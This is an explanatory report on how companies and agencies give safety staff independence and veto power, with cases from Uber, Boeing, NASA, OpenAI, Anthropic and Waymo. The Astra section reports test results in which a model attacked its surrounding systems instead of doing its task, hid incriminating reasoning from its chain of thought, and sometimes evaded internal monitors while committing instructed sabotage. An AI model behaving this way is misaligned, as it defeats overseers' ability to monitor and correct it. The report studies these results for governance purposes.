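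Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put two people back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also created a separate safety department, led by a newcomer with long experience in safety management. The operational safety and operator training teams moved there from operations, which made them independent of the people developing and testing the system. Any ATG employee could now ask for testing to be suspended.

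The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but concluded only that Uber had begun to address its deficiencies. ATG did not expect to finish building its safety management system until 2024. Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, a rival developer, in December 2020, so outsiders never saw whether the new department could delay a commercial launch.

### Boeing's safety chief

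Boeing has the dedicated safety post that Uber lacked, and outsiders can answer much of the first three questions about it from public documents. The company created the post, Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. Don Ruhmann has held it since March 2025 and oversees just over 1,200 people, according to Aerospace America.

Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer originally reported to the company's chief engineer. By the time Don Ruhmann took over, the officer reported directly to the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, and had a seat on the company's Executive Council, according to AviTrader's *Boeing appoints Don Ruhmann as Chief Aerospace Safety Officer* (2025). The change removed a layer of management that could have filtered or softened a warning.

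His official biography, Boeing's *Don Ruhmann*, also describes him as accountable to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee. His office reports to that committee at every regular meeting and to the full board at least twice a year, according to Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026). An outsider would still want to know whether he ever meets the directors without Ortberg present, and whether Ortberg could dismiss him without their consent.

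That direct line matters because Boeing's other route for reporting safety risks goes through the businesses that have aircraft to deliver. The presidents of its business units review their own units' risks and decide which to present at the chief executive's reviews, which take place at least every two months. A president who underrates a risk, deliberately or not, can keep it off the agenda unless the safety chief raises it separately.

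### Employees who certify aircraft for the government

The fourth question is harder to answer at Boeing because more than 1,000 of its employees also act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress first allowed federal officials to delegate aviation approvals in the 1920s. A 2005 rule change allowed the FAA to grant a whole company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets selected employees approve designs, inspect aircraft and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009.

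A Boeing design team prepares evidence that a part meets the safety rules. Another Boeing employee, known as a unit member, then examines the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether it is good enough. In the factory, other unit members inspect finished aircraft before certifying them as fit to fly. While doing this work, unit members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, and Boeing must protect them from interference. But Boeing still pays them, and after their delegated work they may return to ordinary jobs alongside the colleagues whose work they judged.

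The FAA (2020) alleged that between 2017 and 2019, staff in two ODA units at Boeing's South Carolina plant reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA posts. Other managers allegedly harassed unit members to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace them. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the managers also refused to interview a well-qualified unit manager for promotion after that manager had reported undue pressure. The FAA announced that Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle the two cases. The agency also found that the unit members had done their duty despite the pressure, so the alleged misconduct had not led to an improper certificate.

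A year later the FAA asked unit members whether they could raise concerns freely. About 35 per cent described conditions that did not support their independence, and some said managers went "shopping" for a cooperative inspector, according to The Tico Times' *FAA opens Boeing safety review amid reports of pressure* (2021). The survey reportedly covered only 32 people, so 35 per cent is about 11 people. Their answers were enough to justify a closer look, but the sample was too small to estimate how many of the 1,000 felt the same.

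### What the expert panel found

Congress had already ordered a closer review by an expert panel in a law passed after the 737 MAX crashes. The panel, whose members came from NASA, the FAA and universities, among others, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. The resulting FAA report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

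The panel could compare Boeing's documents with what people from the factory floor to the boardroom said they did. But some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and non-disclosure agreements kept proprietary details out of the report. The panel also relied mainly on qualitative evidence, so it could establish that a problem existed more easily than how common it was.

Managers who decided on performance ratings, pay, promotion and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports from within their own chain of command. For example, if an engineer reported that her department had skipped a test, the manager who investigated might also be the one who would rate her that year. Some employees hesitated to report concerns because they feared retaliation.

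Boeing launched Speak Up in 2019 for confidential reports, but employees told an FAA panel that they did not trust its anonymity and were unsure which of several reporting systems to use. Most preferred to tell their own managers. This complicates the case for separate reporting lines, since the immediate boss is often the person staff trust most and can fix a fault the same day. However, the panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded or followed up these conversations. Without such records, a manager could have a faulty bracket replaced without anyone noticing that the same bracket had failed at other plants.

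The panel also concluded that Boeing's reorganised management of its unit members reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but still left some, particularly in salary decisions and furlough ranking (the order in which a company would send people home without pay). Some unit members said that after concerns about interference arose, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. The company supervisors who controlled the pay and careers of engineers in the unit also took part in the yearly audit of those engineers' work for the FAA.

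For some engineers, the new reporting line existed only "on paper". They had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but an unfinished reorganisation would look the same, and the panel said the changes were not fully implemented. An outsider who finds such a gap should go back a year later and ask staff which supervisor wrote their last performance review.

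### How far Boeing has carried out the recommendations

The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency said it was tracking each one to completion, and that its senior leaders would meet Boeing weekly to review progress on the recommendations and the findings of a separate audit. Neither the FAA nor Boeing appears to have published how many of the recommendations are closed.

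Boeing's own accounts are positive but imprecise. Its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes each of its actions in response as "either complete or substantially underway", which could mean that nearly all are finished or that few are. Boeing is more definite about the reporting line in *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, updated in July 2026. It says it has finished reorganising unit members, who now have an independent reporting structure and dozens of new senior managers. Boeing's list there does not mention salary or furlough ranking, so outsiders should treat the panel's most specific concern about retaliation as unresolved.

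Boeing has also stopped assigning a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who submitted it, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. But the panel was concerned about the whole chain of command, so it also matters whether a manager two levels up can still receive the case. The number of reports rose by 220 per cent between 2023 and 2024. A senior Boeing engineer interpreted this as a sign that staff felt more comfortable raising issues, but staff may also have had more to report, or have responded to the company's campaign for reports after a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 in flight in January 2024.

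Better evidence comes from a yearly survey of unit members, which an outside firm runs for Boeing under FAA oversight. The share who said they had experienced interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9 per cent in 2022 to 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024. More than 900 Boeing employees received the 2024 survey and 67 per cent replied, so 8.9 per cent of respondents is a little over 50 people. The trend is encouraging, but people who fear retaliation may be less willing to answer, and the survey's percentages don't show how serious each case was, though a single approval given under pressure can matter more than hundreds of others.

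When the FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a range of violations, it described a Boeing employee outside the ODA pressing a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The case shows a limit of any reorganisation, because giving a unit member a new manager does not stop other colleagues from applying pressure. It doesn't show that Boeing's later reforms failed, since the violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, while the panel was still at work.

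Unit members can report undue pressure to the FAA, but its inspector general found that 15 of 34 such allegations had gone unresolved for more than a year (Anchorage Daily News, *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog*, 2024). FAA managers did not know about open inquiries into such allegations when they began the process of expanding Boeing's delegated powers (AIN, *DOT IG*, 2024). Employees whose complaints go unresolved for that long may not report pressure again.

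The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) gave the task back to Boeing after finding comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. Alternating was a useful test of independence because if pressure had made Boeing's inspectors lenient, they should have found fewer faults than the FAA's did. But everyone involved knew about the comparison, and it covered the last inspection in the factory, not the work of the engineers who approve designs years earlier.

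### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA tried a more radical separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the agency's organisation as well as the foam that had damaged the wing. The shuttle programme set its own technical requirements and could waive them, but it was also responsible for schedule and cost. NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but that office had no direct authority over safety staff at the field centres, who still relied for funding on the programmes and centres they were supposed to check.

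The investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical standards and have sole power to grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

Suppose the rules required a seal to pass a test at minus 5 degrees, and engineers had tested it only at zero. Under the old arrangement, the programme could waive the rule and fly. The Columbia investigators recommended taking control of both waivers and funding away from the programme. The programme manager would then have to run the test, change the seal or persuade an engineer whose salary and promotion did not depend on the launch date. Boeing's reorganisation changed who supervises the people making such judgements,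 but Boeing still employs them.

NASA placed the technical authority under its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to make technical decisions in their own fields. By 2006 it had changed this so that the authority ran through the engineering directors at its field centres, who were closer to the projects, with parallel lines of authority for safety and crew health. The programmes still do not control its funding. Before a programme manager can formally accept a risk to human life, these technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to it must consent. Disputes can go up to NASA's administrator.

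In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their case and overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July. Their separate reporting line ensured that their objection reached him without being softened and went on the record, but it did not give them the power to stop the launch.

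A company would have difficulty copying NASA's model in full. NASA's headquarters gets its budget from Congress and can fund safety checkers without asking programme managers, whereas a company's safety budget usually comes from executives who are also responsible for its profits.

### The risk of learning too late

Separating safety staff from the product team can also leave them uninformed, because they may not see a design until it is finished and expensive to change. The product team may prefer this, since Aghion and Tirole identified a motive for telling less to someone with a veto. A head of safety with a protected salary and a direct line to the board achieves little if she first hears about the braking problem a week before launch.

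The FAA panel found signs at Boeing that a rule meant to protect the certifying staff had made it harder for them to learn what they were certifying. Some members of the certifying unit and their colleagues were reluctant to talk to each other about compliance, and some interviewees said people could mistake a heated discussion for interference. In parts of the company, engineers could not exchange information openly with unit members during the design phase.

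Boeing tries to solve the problem by bringing safety staff in early. Ruhmann told Aerospace America that his team should join when the company first judges whether a new technology is ready, because a hazard found after production begins can force a costly redesign. His engineers also lead the safety analyses needed to certify an aircraft, so they do not have to wait for the design team's results. Unit members take part in design reviews and help write the company's standard design practices.

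Early involvement weakens independence more subtly. An engineer who has spent three years helping shape a design may find it hard to reject, and may be slow to see a flaw in her own analysis. Hiring a safety chief from the product side involves the same trade-off. Ruhmann previously led design and certification work on the 777-9, a new airliner, and his safety engineers now lead the analyses needed to certify it. He probably knows better than any outsider where its problems might be, but he may have to question decisions he once made.

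A company can reduce the conflict by having a safety engineer sit with the design team from its first meeting, so that she has access to information, while a manager outside the team sets her pay, rates her work and decides whether she keeps her job. NASA's revised arrangement roughly follows this pattern. An outsider should therefore ask when safety staff joined the project as well as who manages them. Regulators can check the answers against design-review records and performance reviews, and a job candidate can ask prospective colleagues both questions.

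## Testing whether anyone can stop a launch

A protected reporting line makes it safer to object to a launch, but it doesn't determine whether the objection can stop the launch. In 2006, NASA's administrator heard objections to launching Discovery and overruled them.

Companies often say their safety staff have a veto. People use that word for four powers: advising against a launch, delaying it, blocking it, and having to approve it before it can proceed. An outsider can tell them apart by asking who can override the person holding the power, whether anyone records the override, and whether the launch goes ahead if nobody acts.

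### Four powers behind one word

In the robotaxi example, the launch is on 1 March, and on 24 February the head of safety reads that the cars brake late in heavy rain.

If she can only advise, the vice president can read her memo and launch anyway. If she can delay, she can hold the launch for a fixed period, perhaps ten working days. The engineers asked for six weeks, so they could repeat only some tests before the launch goes ahead. If she can block, her objection keeps the cars off the road until she is satisfied or someone senior overrules her. If her approval is required, no car leaves the depot until she signs, even if she raises no objection.

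| Power | Who can usually override it | What a good record contains | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Whoever makes the decision, simply by disagreeing | The advice and the reason for rejecting it | The launch goes ahead |
| Delaying | A senior executive who can shorten the delay | The dates, and the work done in between | The launch goes ahead on time |
| Blocking | Whoever the rules name, often the chief executive | A signed override with reasons | The launch goes ahead |
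| Approving | Whoever may sign instead or waive the rule | The signature or the waiver | The launch waits |

A company can give its head of safety the power to block a launch, or it can require her approval before launching. Either rule stops the launch if she objects, but they have different effects if she doesn't respond, perhaps because she is on leave or the test results reach her in a pile of 40 files. If she only has the power to block, the launch goes ahead. Requiring her approval protects the public better when information arrives late or staff are overworked, but it also puts her under pressure to sign files she hasn't read.

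An override does not necessarily mean that the company has behaved badly. Safety officers can be wrong, and a delay can lead to deaths if the new product would have replaced something more dangerous, so somebody has to settle the disagreement. It matters more whether the person who overrides them has to answer for the decision. A chief executive who must send the board a written reason has to be ready to defend it later, which is not the case if an informal conversation is enough. Outsiders also cannot distinguish an unrecorded override from agreement.

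### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides on a release, and the Safety Advisory Group can only advise them. A board committee can halt the release, but nobody in management has the right under this process to stop the chief executive.

OpenAI has added a stronger check at an earlier stage. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the Astra model, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". If this works as described, staff can't use a model until it passes a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The overview doesn't specify who judges the result or who may waive the test.

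At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, these two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. The officer's duties also include approving relevant development and release decisions, a power OpenAI's advisers don't have.

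Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but if the chief executive prevails, the officer is in effect an adviser, even though the company also collects the officer's signature. An investor could ask Anthropic which reading is right, and a job candidate could ask whether the two have ever disagreed.

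Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They receive the internal feedback along with the report, so they see an employee's written criticism even if both executives rejected it. They must approve the decision beforehand only when a comparison with the risks from other developers is a major part of the case for going ahead.

The policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison plays a major role. In practice the two executives probably do, and they would lose sole control of the decision if they answered yes. Anthropic handles a similar question better elsewhere in the policy, where a report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks so. If the same rule applied to comparisons with competitors, the board or the trust could claim the right to approve the decision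 without waiting to be asked.

Timing also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, although it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A later Risk Report must discuss how the company decided to use such models internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Because this review comes after staff have started using the model, it cannot prevent that first use, though it may improve later decisions.

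Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, regularly installs new versions of its driving software in cars that already carry passengers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding whether a new version is ready. Reviewers assess the risk that would remain after release, and the company's governance process then approves the version or holds it back. The criteria draw on Waymo's experience but are meant for the whole industry and are not tied to one company's technology. The paper is therefore better evidence of how Waymo thinks about approval than of who could have stopped a particular release.

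| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with criticism from colleagues | Company reviewers, using set criteria |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own governance process |
| Who else can intervene? | A board committee can halt a release | The board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Regulators, within the limits of each state's rules |
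| Where would dissent appear? | In the group's recommendation | In the feedback sent to the board and the trust | In internal review records |
| What if nobody approves? | The new model stays unreleased | The new model stays unreleased | The old software stays on the road |

The last row matters most for Waymo. Withholding approval keeps a fault in new software away from the public, but it does nothing about a fault in the software the cars already use. Someone needs the power to stop an operation to protect the public from that second kind of fault.

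### Two ways round a safety board

Written chains describe what should happen. Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit tried in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, gives a rare view of how two cases unfolded at OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival AI developer, accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission.

Both cases concern the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its investor and business partner. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed that models reaching certain levels of capability would need a review before their first release or later use in other products.

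Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think GPT-4 itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, since more powerful models would need a process people could rely on.

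Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reported that OpenAI had advised against testing GPT-4 in India and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there and confirmed it only after the magazine published its findings. Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the deployment at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff or the leaders did not learn that Microsoft had ignored it. It is therefore unclear who at OpenAI knew about the deployment, and when.

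The board's weakness is clearer. Microsoft had the model and controlled the search engine, so it could launch without anyone's help. A veto works only when the launch cannot go ahead without the person who holds it. Microsoft has also cited GPT-4 as having gone through the joint review. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the Indian test had begun. When a company says it reviewed a product, an outsider should ask when the review took place and when any member of the public first used the product, including in trials and through partners.

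The other case involved no partner. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her the company's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, another senior executive, and sent the model through the board anyway. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

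According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more damaging claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's account contradicts this and deserves more weight, because she was describing her own actions under oath, while Molo was arguing a case. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Molo could prove the claim.

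Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. That general defence, as reported, does not address what the lawyers had said about GPT-4 Turbo. The court did not resolve that question either. The judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

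Murati has since co-founded her own AI company, which gives her some interest in OpenAI's reputation. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'* 2026), and described her criticism of him as entirely about management. Her account is credible, but it is one side of a private conversation.

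If she is right, GPT-4 Turbo nearly reached the public without a review by the board, and nobody would have had to override the board's judgement. Altman may have misunderstood the legal advice, but the effect would have been the same. The review took place because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and checked, which a project manager might not have done.

For this reason, an outsider who finds that someone has the power to block or approve launches should also ask who decides whether that power applies to a given launch. A company can close much of this gap with little effort by requiring the lawyer who grants an exemption to put it in writing, sign it and send a copy to the safety board.

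These cases are weaker evidence about OpenAI today because both predate the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. A more recent test came in the summer of 2026.

### The pause before Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had reached that conclusion the previous night, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and released the model 27 days later.

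| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | It paused some uses of its models in research, and some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls |
| 18 August | Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many Astra tasks remained paused |
| 28 August | It restarted the large training run |
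| 1 September | It concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It released Astra |

OpenAI gave up time and resources for the pause. On 18 August, it wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. A company that only wanted to look careful could have announced a review and let the training continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

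OpenAI also appears to have acted without an outside order. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company volunteered its plan to delay. So somebody at OpenAI had the authority to interrupt valuable work, and used it before the public had access to the model.

It is much less clear who that was. None of OpenAI's four announcements between 7 August and 3 September mentions the Safety Advisory Group or describes a disagreement. The group may have recommended a pause that Altman did not want, or Altman may have wanted one from the start. Either would fit the announcements, but only the first would show that safety staff can change a decision against the decision-maker's wishes.

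The Hugging Face incident makes OpenAI's motive for the slowdown harder to identify, because it gave the company legal, commercial and security reasons to tighten its controls whatever it thought about Astra. OpenAI says the two-week training pause, which included some of Astra's training, followed that incident. The Critical threshold therefore shouldn't be credited with the whole slowdown.

Outsiders also cannot measure how long the release was delayed. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted that OpenAI had set no launch date. If OpenAI had privately planned to launch on 10 August, the safety work delayed the release by more than three weeks, but if it had planned for early September, the work may not have delayed the release at all. The large training run was probably the most expensive thing OpenAI held back, but it appears to have been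 for future versions of Astra, so holding it back would not have delayed the released version.

The company also said from the beginning that it would eventually release Astra. Of the four powers, the public saw the power to delay. Whether anyone at OpenAI could have blocked the release for good remains untested.

The sequence does not fully test OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model either. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI said only that Astra might be Critical, and it continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated the model Critical while judging its safeguards inadequate, which is when the rule would most clearly have required a full halt.

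OpenAI may have acted early, before the rule forced it to, or it may have waited to confirm the rating until the rule would no longer interfere with its plans. Knowing when it received its test results would help show which explanation is right. If the decisive results came in late August, the timing is unremarkable, but if they came on 9 August, OpenAI would have to explain why it took three more weeks to confirm the rating.

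By release, OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer in some respects than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also set up a simulation, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

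But one safeguard had become less dependable. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI responded that these findings came mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

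That is a reasonable argument for release, and the disclosure was useful, but somebody still had to decide that the weakness was acceptable. An outsider who could obtain only one document about Astra should ask for the Safety Advisory Group's final recommendation, with its date, any dissent, and the chief executive's reply.

### Austin's request to Waymo

Delaying a product before launch is easier than withdrawing one that customers already use. In late 2025, Waymo had to decide whether to withdraw its service in Austin, Texas.

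Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its signals are flashing. On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents happened in November, after Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. In one incident, a car drove on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were picking up and dropping off children, until the company could show that the cars would obey the law.

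Waymo kept operating during those hours. In December it filed a voluntary recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that covered about 3,000 vehicles. The recall consisted of a software update that Waymo had already installed by 17 November. The district recorded further violations after that date, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation.

The district asked Waymo to pause in Austin only at certain hours, after an update had not solved the problem. Waymo had a serious argument for carrying on. Nobody had been hurt, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that its cars had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. During a pause, some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. But a good average safety record does not show that the cars were safe around school buses.

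Since 2017, Texas law has prevented local authorities from regulating driverless vehicles, so the school district could advise, but neither it nor the city could order the cars off the road. The cars kept running unless someone acted, whereas a new software version isn't released until someone approves it.

Waymo could stop its cars at short notice. In December 2025 it suspended its San Francisco service when a power cut left some of them stationary at dark traffic lights. Its decision in Austin therefore reflected a judgement about the risk rather than a technical obstacle. Outsiders cannot tell from the dispute who made that judgement or whether any safety staff agreed with the district. A regulator could ask Waymo whether it had a written rule for such cases. For example, a rule might suspend service at the affected hours if a second violation followed a failed fix, unless a named executive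 signed an exception.

### Why counting vetoes misleads

The number of launches that a company's safety staff have stopped is hard for an investor to interpret on its own, because staff may leave a veto unused either when everyone fears it or when everyone ignores it.

Two hypothetical robotaxi companies, Alder and Birch, each make 20 launches in a year. At Alder, the teams know that the head of safety will reject a launch if the safety evidence is weak, so they postpone five launches and fix the faults before asking for her approval. At Birch, the chief executive overruled the head of safety twice the year before, so she has stopped objecting, and five launches go ahead with faults she knew about. Both companies can truthfully report 20 approvals and no vetoes.

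A high number of blocked launches is no easier to interpret. It may reflect a determined safety officer, or design teams that learn of her requirements too late to meet them. She may also block many small software changes but fail to stop the one launch the company cares about.

After OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, Anthropic didn't pause because it was well prepared. But outsiders would see the same thing if the Responsible Scaling Officer had wanted to pause and the chief executive had refused. OpenAI's pause is equally ambiguous, since it may show that the company can stop when it needs to, or that it had let its models advance faster than its security.

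Launch dates are more informative than vetoes. An outsider can ask when a team first planned to launch, when it did launch, and why the dates differed. Alder's records would show five dates that moved for safety reasons, and Birch's would show none. Outsiders can also ask about conditions placed on a launch, such as allowing it only in dry weather or without a risky feature. Regulators may be able to demand these records. Journalists can compare early announcements with actual launches, and a job candidate can ask an interviewer to describe the last date that moved and who moved it.

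The most useful single case is one in which the safety staff and a powerful executive disagreed. It can be informative even if the safety staff lost, as NASA's override in 2006 left a record of who objected and who decided. A year of unanimous approvals at Birch would leave no disagreement to examine. If a company says that no such disagreement has ever occurred, an outsider can ask an engineer, a safety manager and a product manager separately who could stop tomorrow's launch, and whom they would have to call to do it.

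## Checking what the board knows and can do

When a chief executive overrules the safety staff, the board of directors is usually the only body in the company that can reverse the decision. In the robotaxi example, the chief executive had to send the board a copy of any override. Suppose he signs one on 26 February, the cars start carrying passengers on 1 March, and the directors next meet on 14 April. The override is on page 212 of a file his own staff prepared. The directors could have suspended the service at any time, but for six weeks they didn't know they had a reason to.

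Four checks help an outsider judge a board, or the committee it puts in charge of safety.

| Check | A strong answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What may it order? | A halt to a launch or an operation, without the chief executive's consent | Committee charters, agreements with regulators |
| How does it learn of problems? | From safety staff directly, as well as from executives | Annual filings, court rulings, testimony |
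| Who works for it? | Staff or experts whom it chooses and the executives do not pay | Job notices, annual reports |
| Can the people it oversees remove its members, or do its members profit from what they oversee? | Only outsiders can remove them, and they hold no shares, contracts or promises of a job | Prospectuses, company charters, conflict-of-interest policies |

### Boeing's board before the 737 MAX crashes

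Boeing's directors had ample legal power before the two 737 MAX crashes, but they received little information about safety. Pension funds from New York and Colorado later sued them on the company's behalf. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, allowed the main claim to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

Delaware law makes it hard to hold directors liable for poor oversight. Shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting to the board or by knowingly ignoring such a system's warnings. Zurn found that the pension funds had adequately alleged both. On their account, no board committee was responsible for the safety of Boeing's aircraft, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers did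 report to the board, but mostly about the business. The directors did not hold a call about the first crash, in October 2018, until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

Much of this came from Boeing's own records. Shareholders in a Delaware company can ask to inspect certain documents, and the funds had obtained more than 630,000 pages. If the minutes of a meeting didn't mention safety, Zurn could infer that the directors had not discussed it. Shareholders can still ask to inspect documents, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed this right, mainly to formal records such as minutes and board papers.

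The ruling rests on the funds' allegations, which were never tested at trial. The two sides settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work for the FAA.

Boeing's board closed its most obvious gap in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash, by forming the Aerospace Safety Committee, to which the safety chief now reports. The committee had existed for more than four years when a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 in January 2024. Directors aren't expected to check the bolts on a panel, so the accident is only weak evidence against the committee. But a committee can act only on problems it hears about, and at that time many Boeing employees still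 distrusted the company's reporting system.

The legal standard is also low. A board that receives a safety report every quarter and barely reads it would probably satisfy a Delaware court, so the absence of a lawsuit does not show that oversight is good.

### How OpenAI's safety committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior technical staff were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members knew the technology well, but several of them, including Altman, were in effect reviewing their own work.

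That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 the committee became independent of management, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the technical staff left. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a model that the other directors wanted to release.

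The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025 because the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, each set conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. A non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control.

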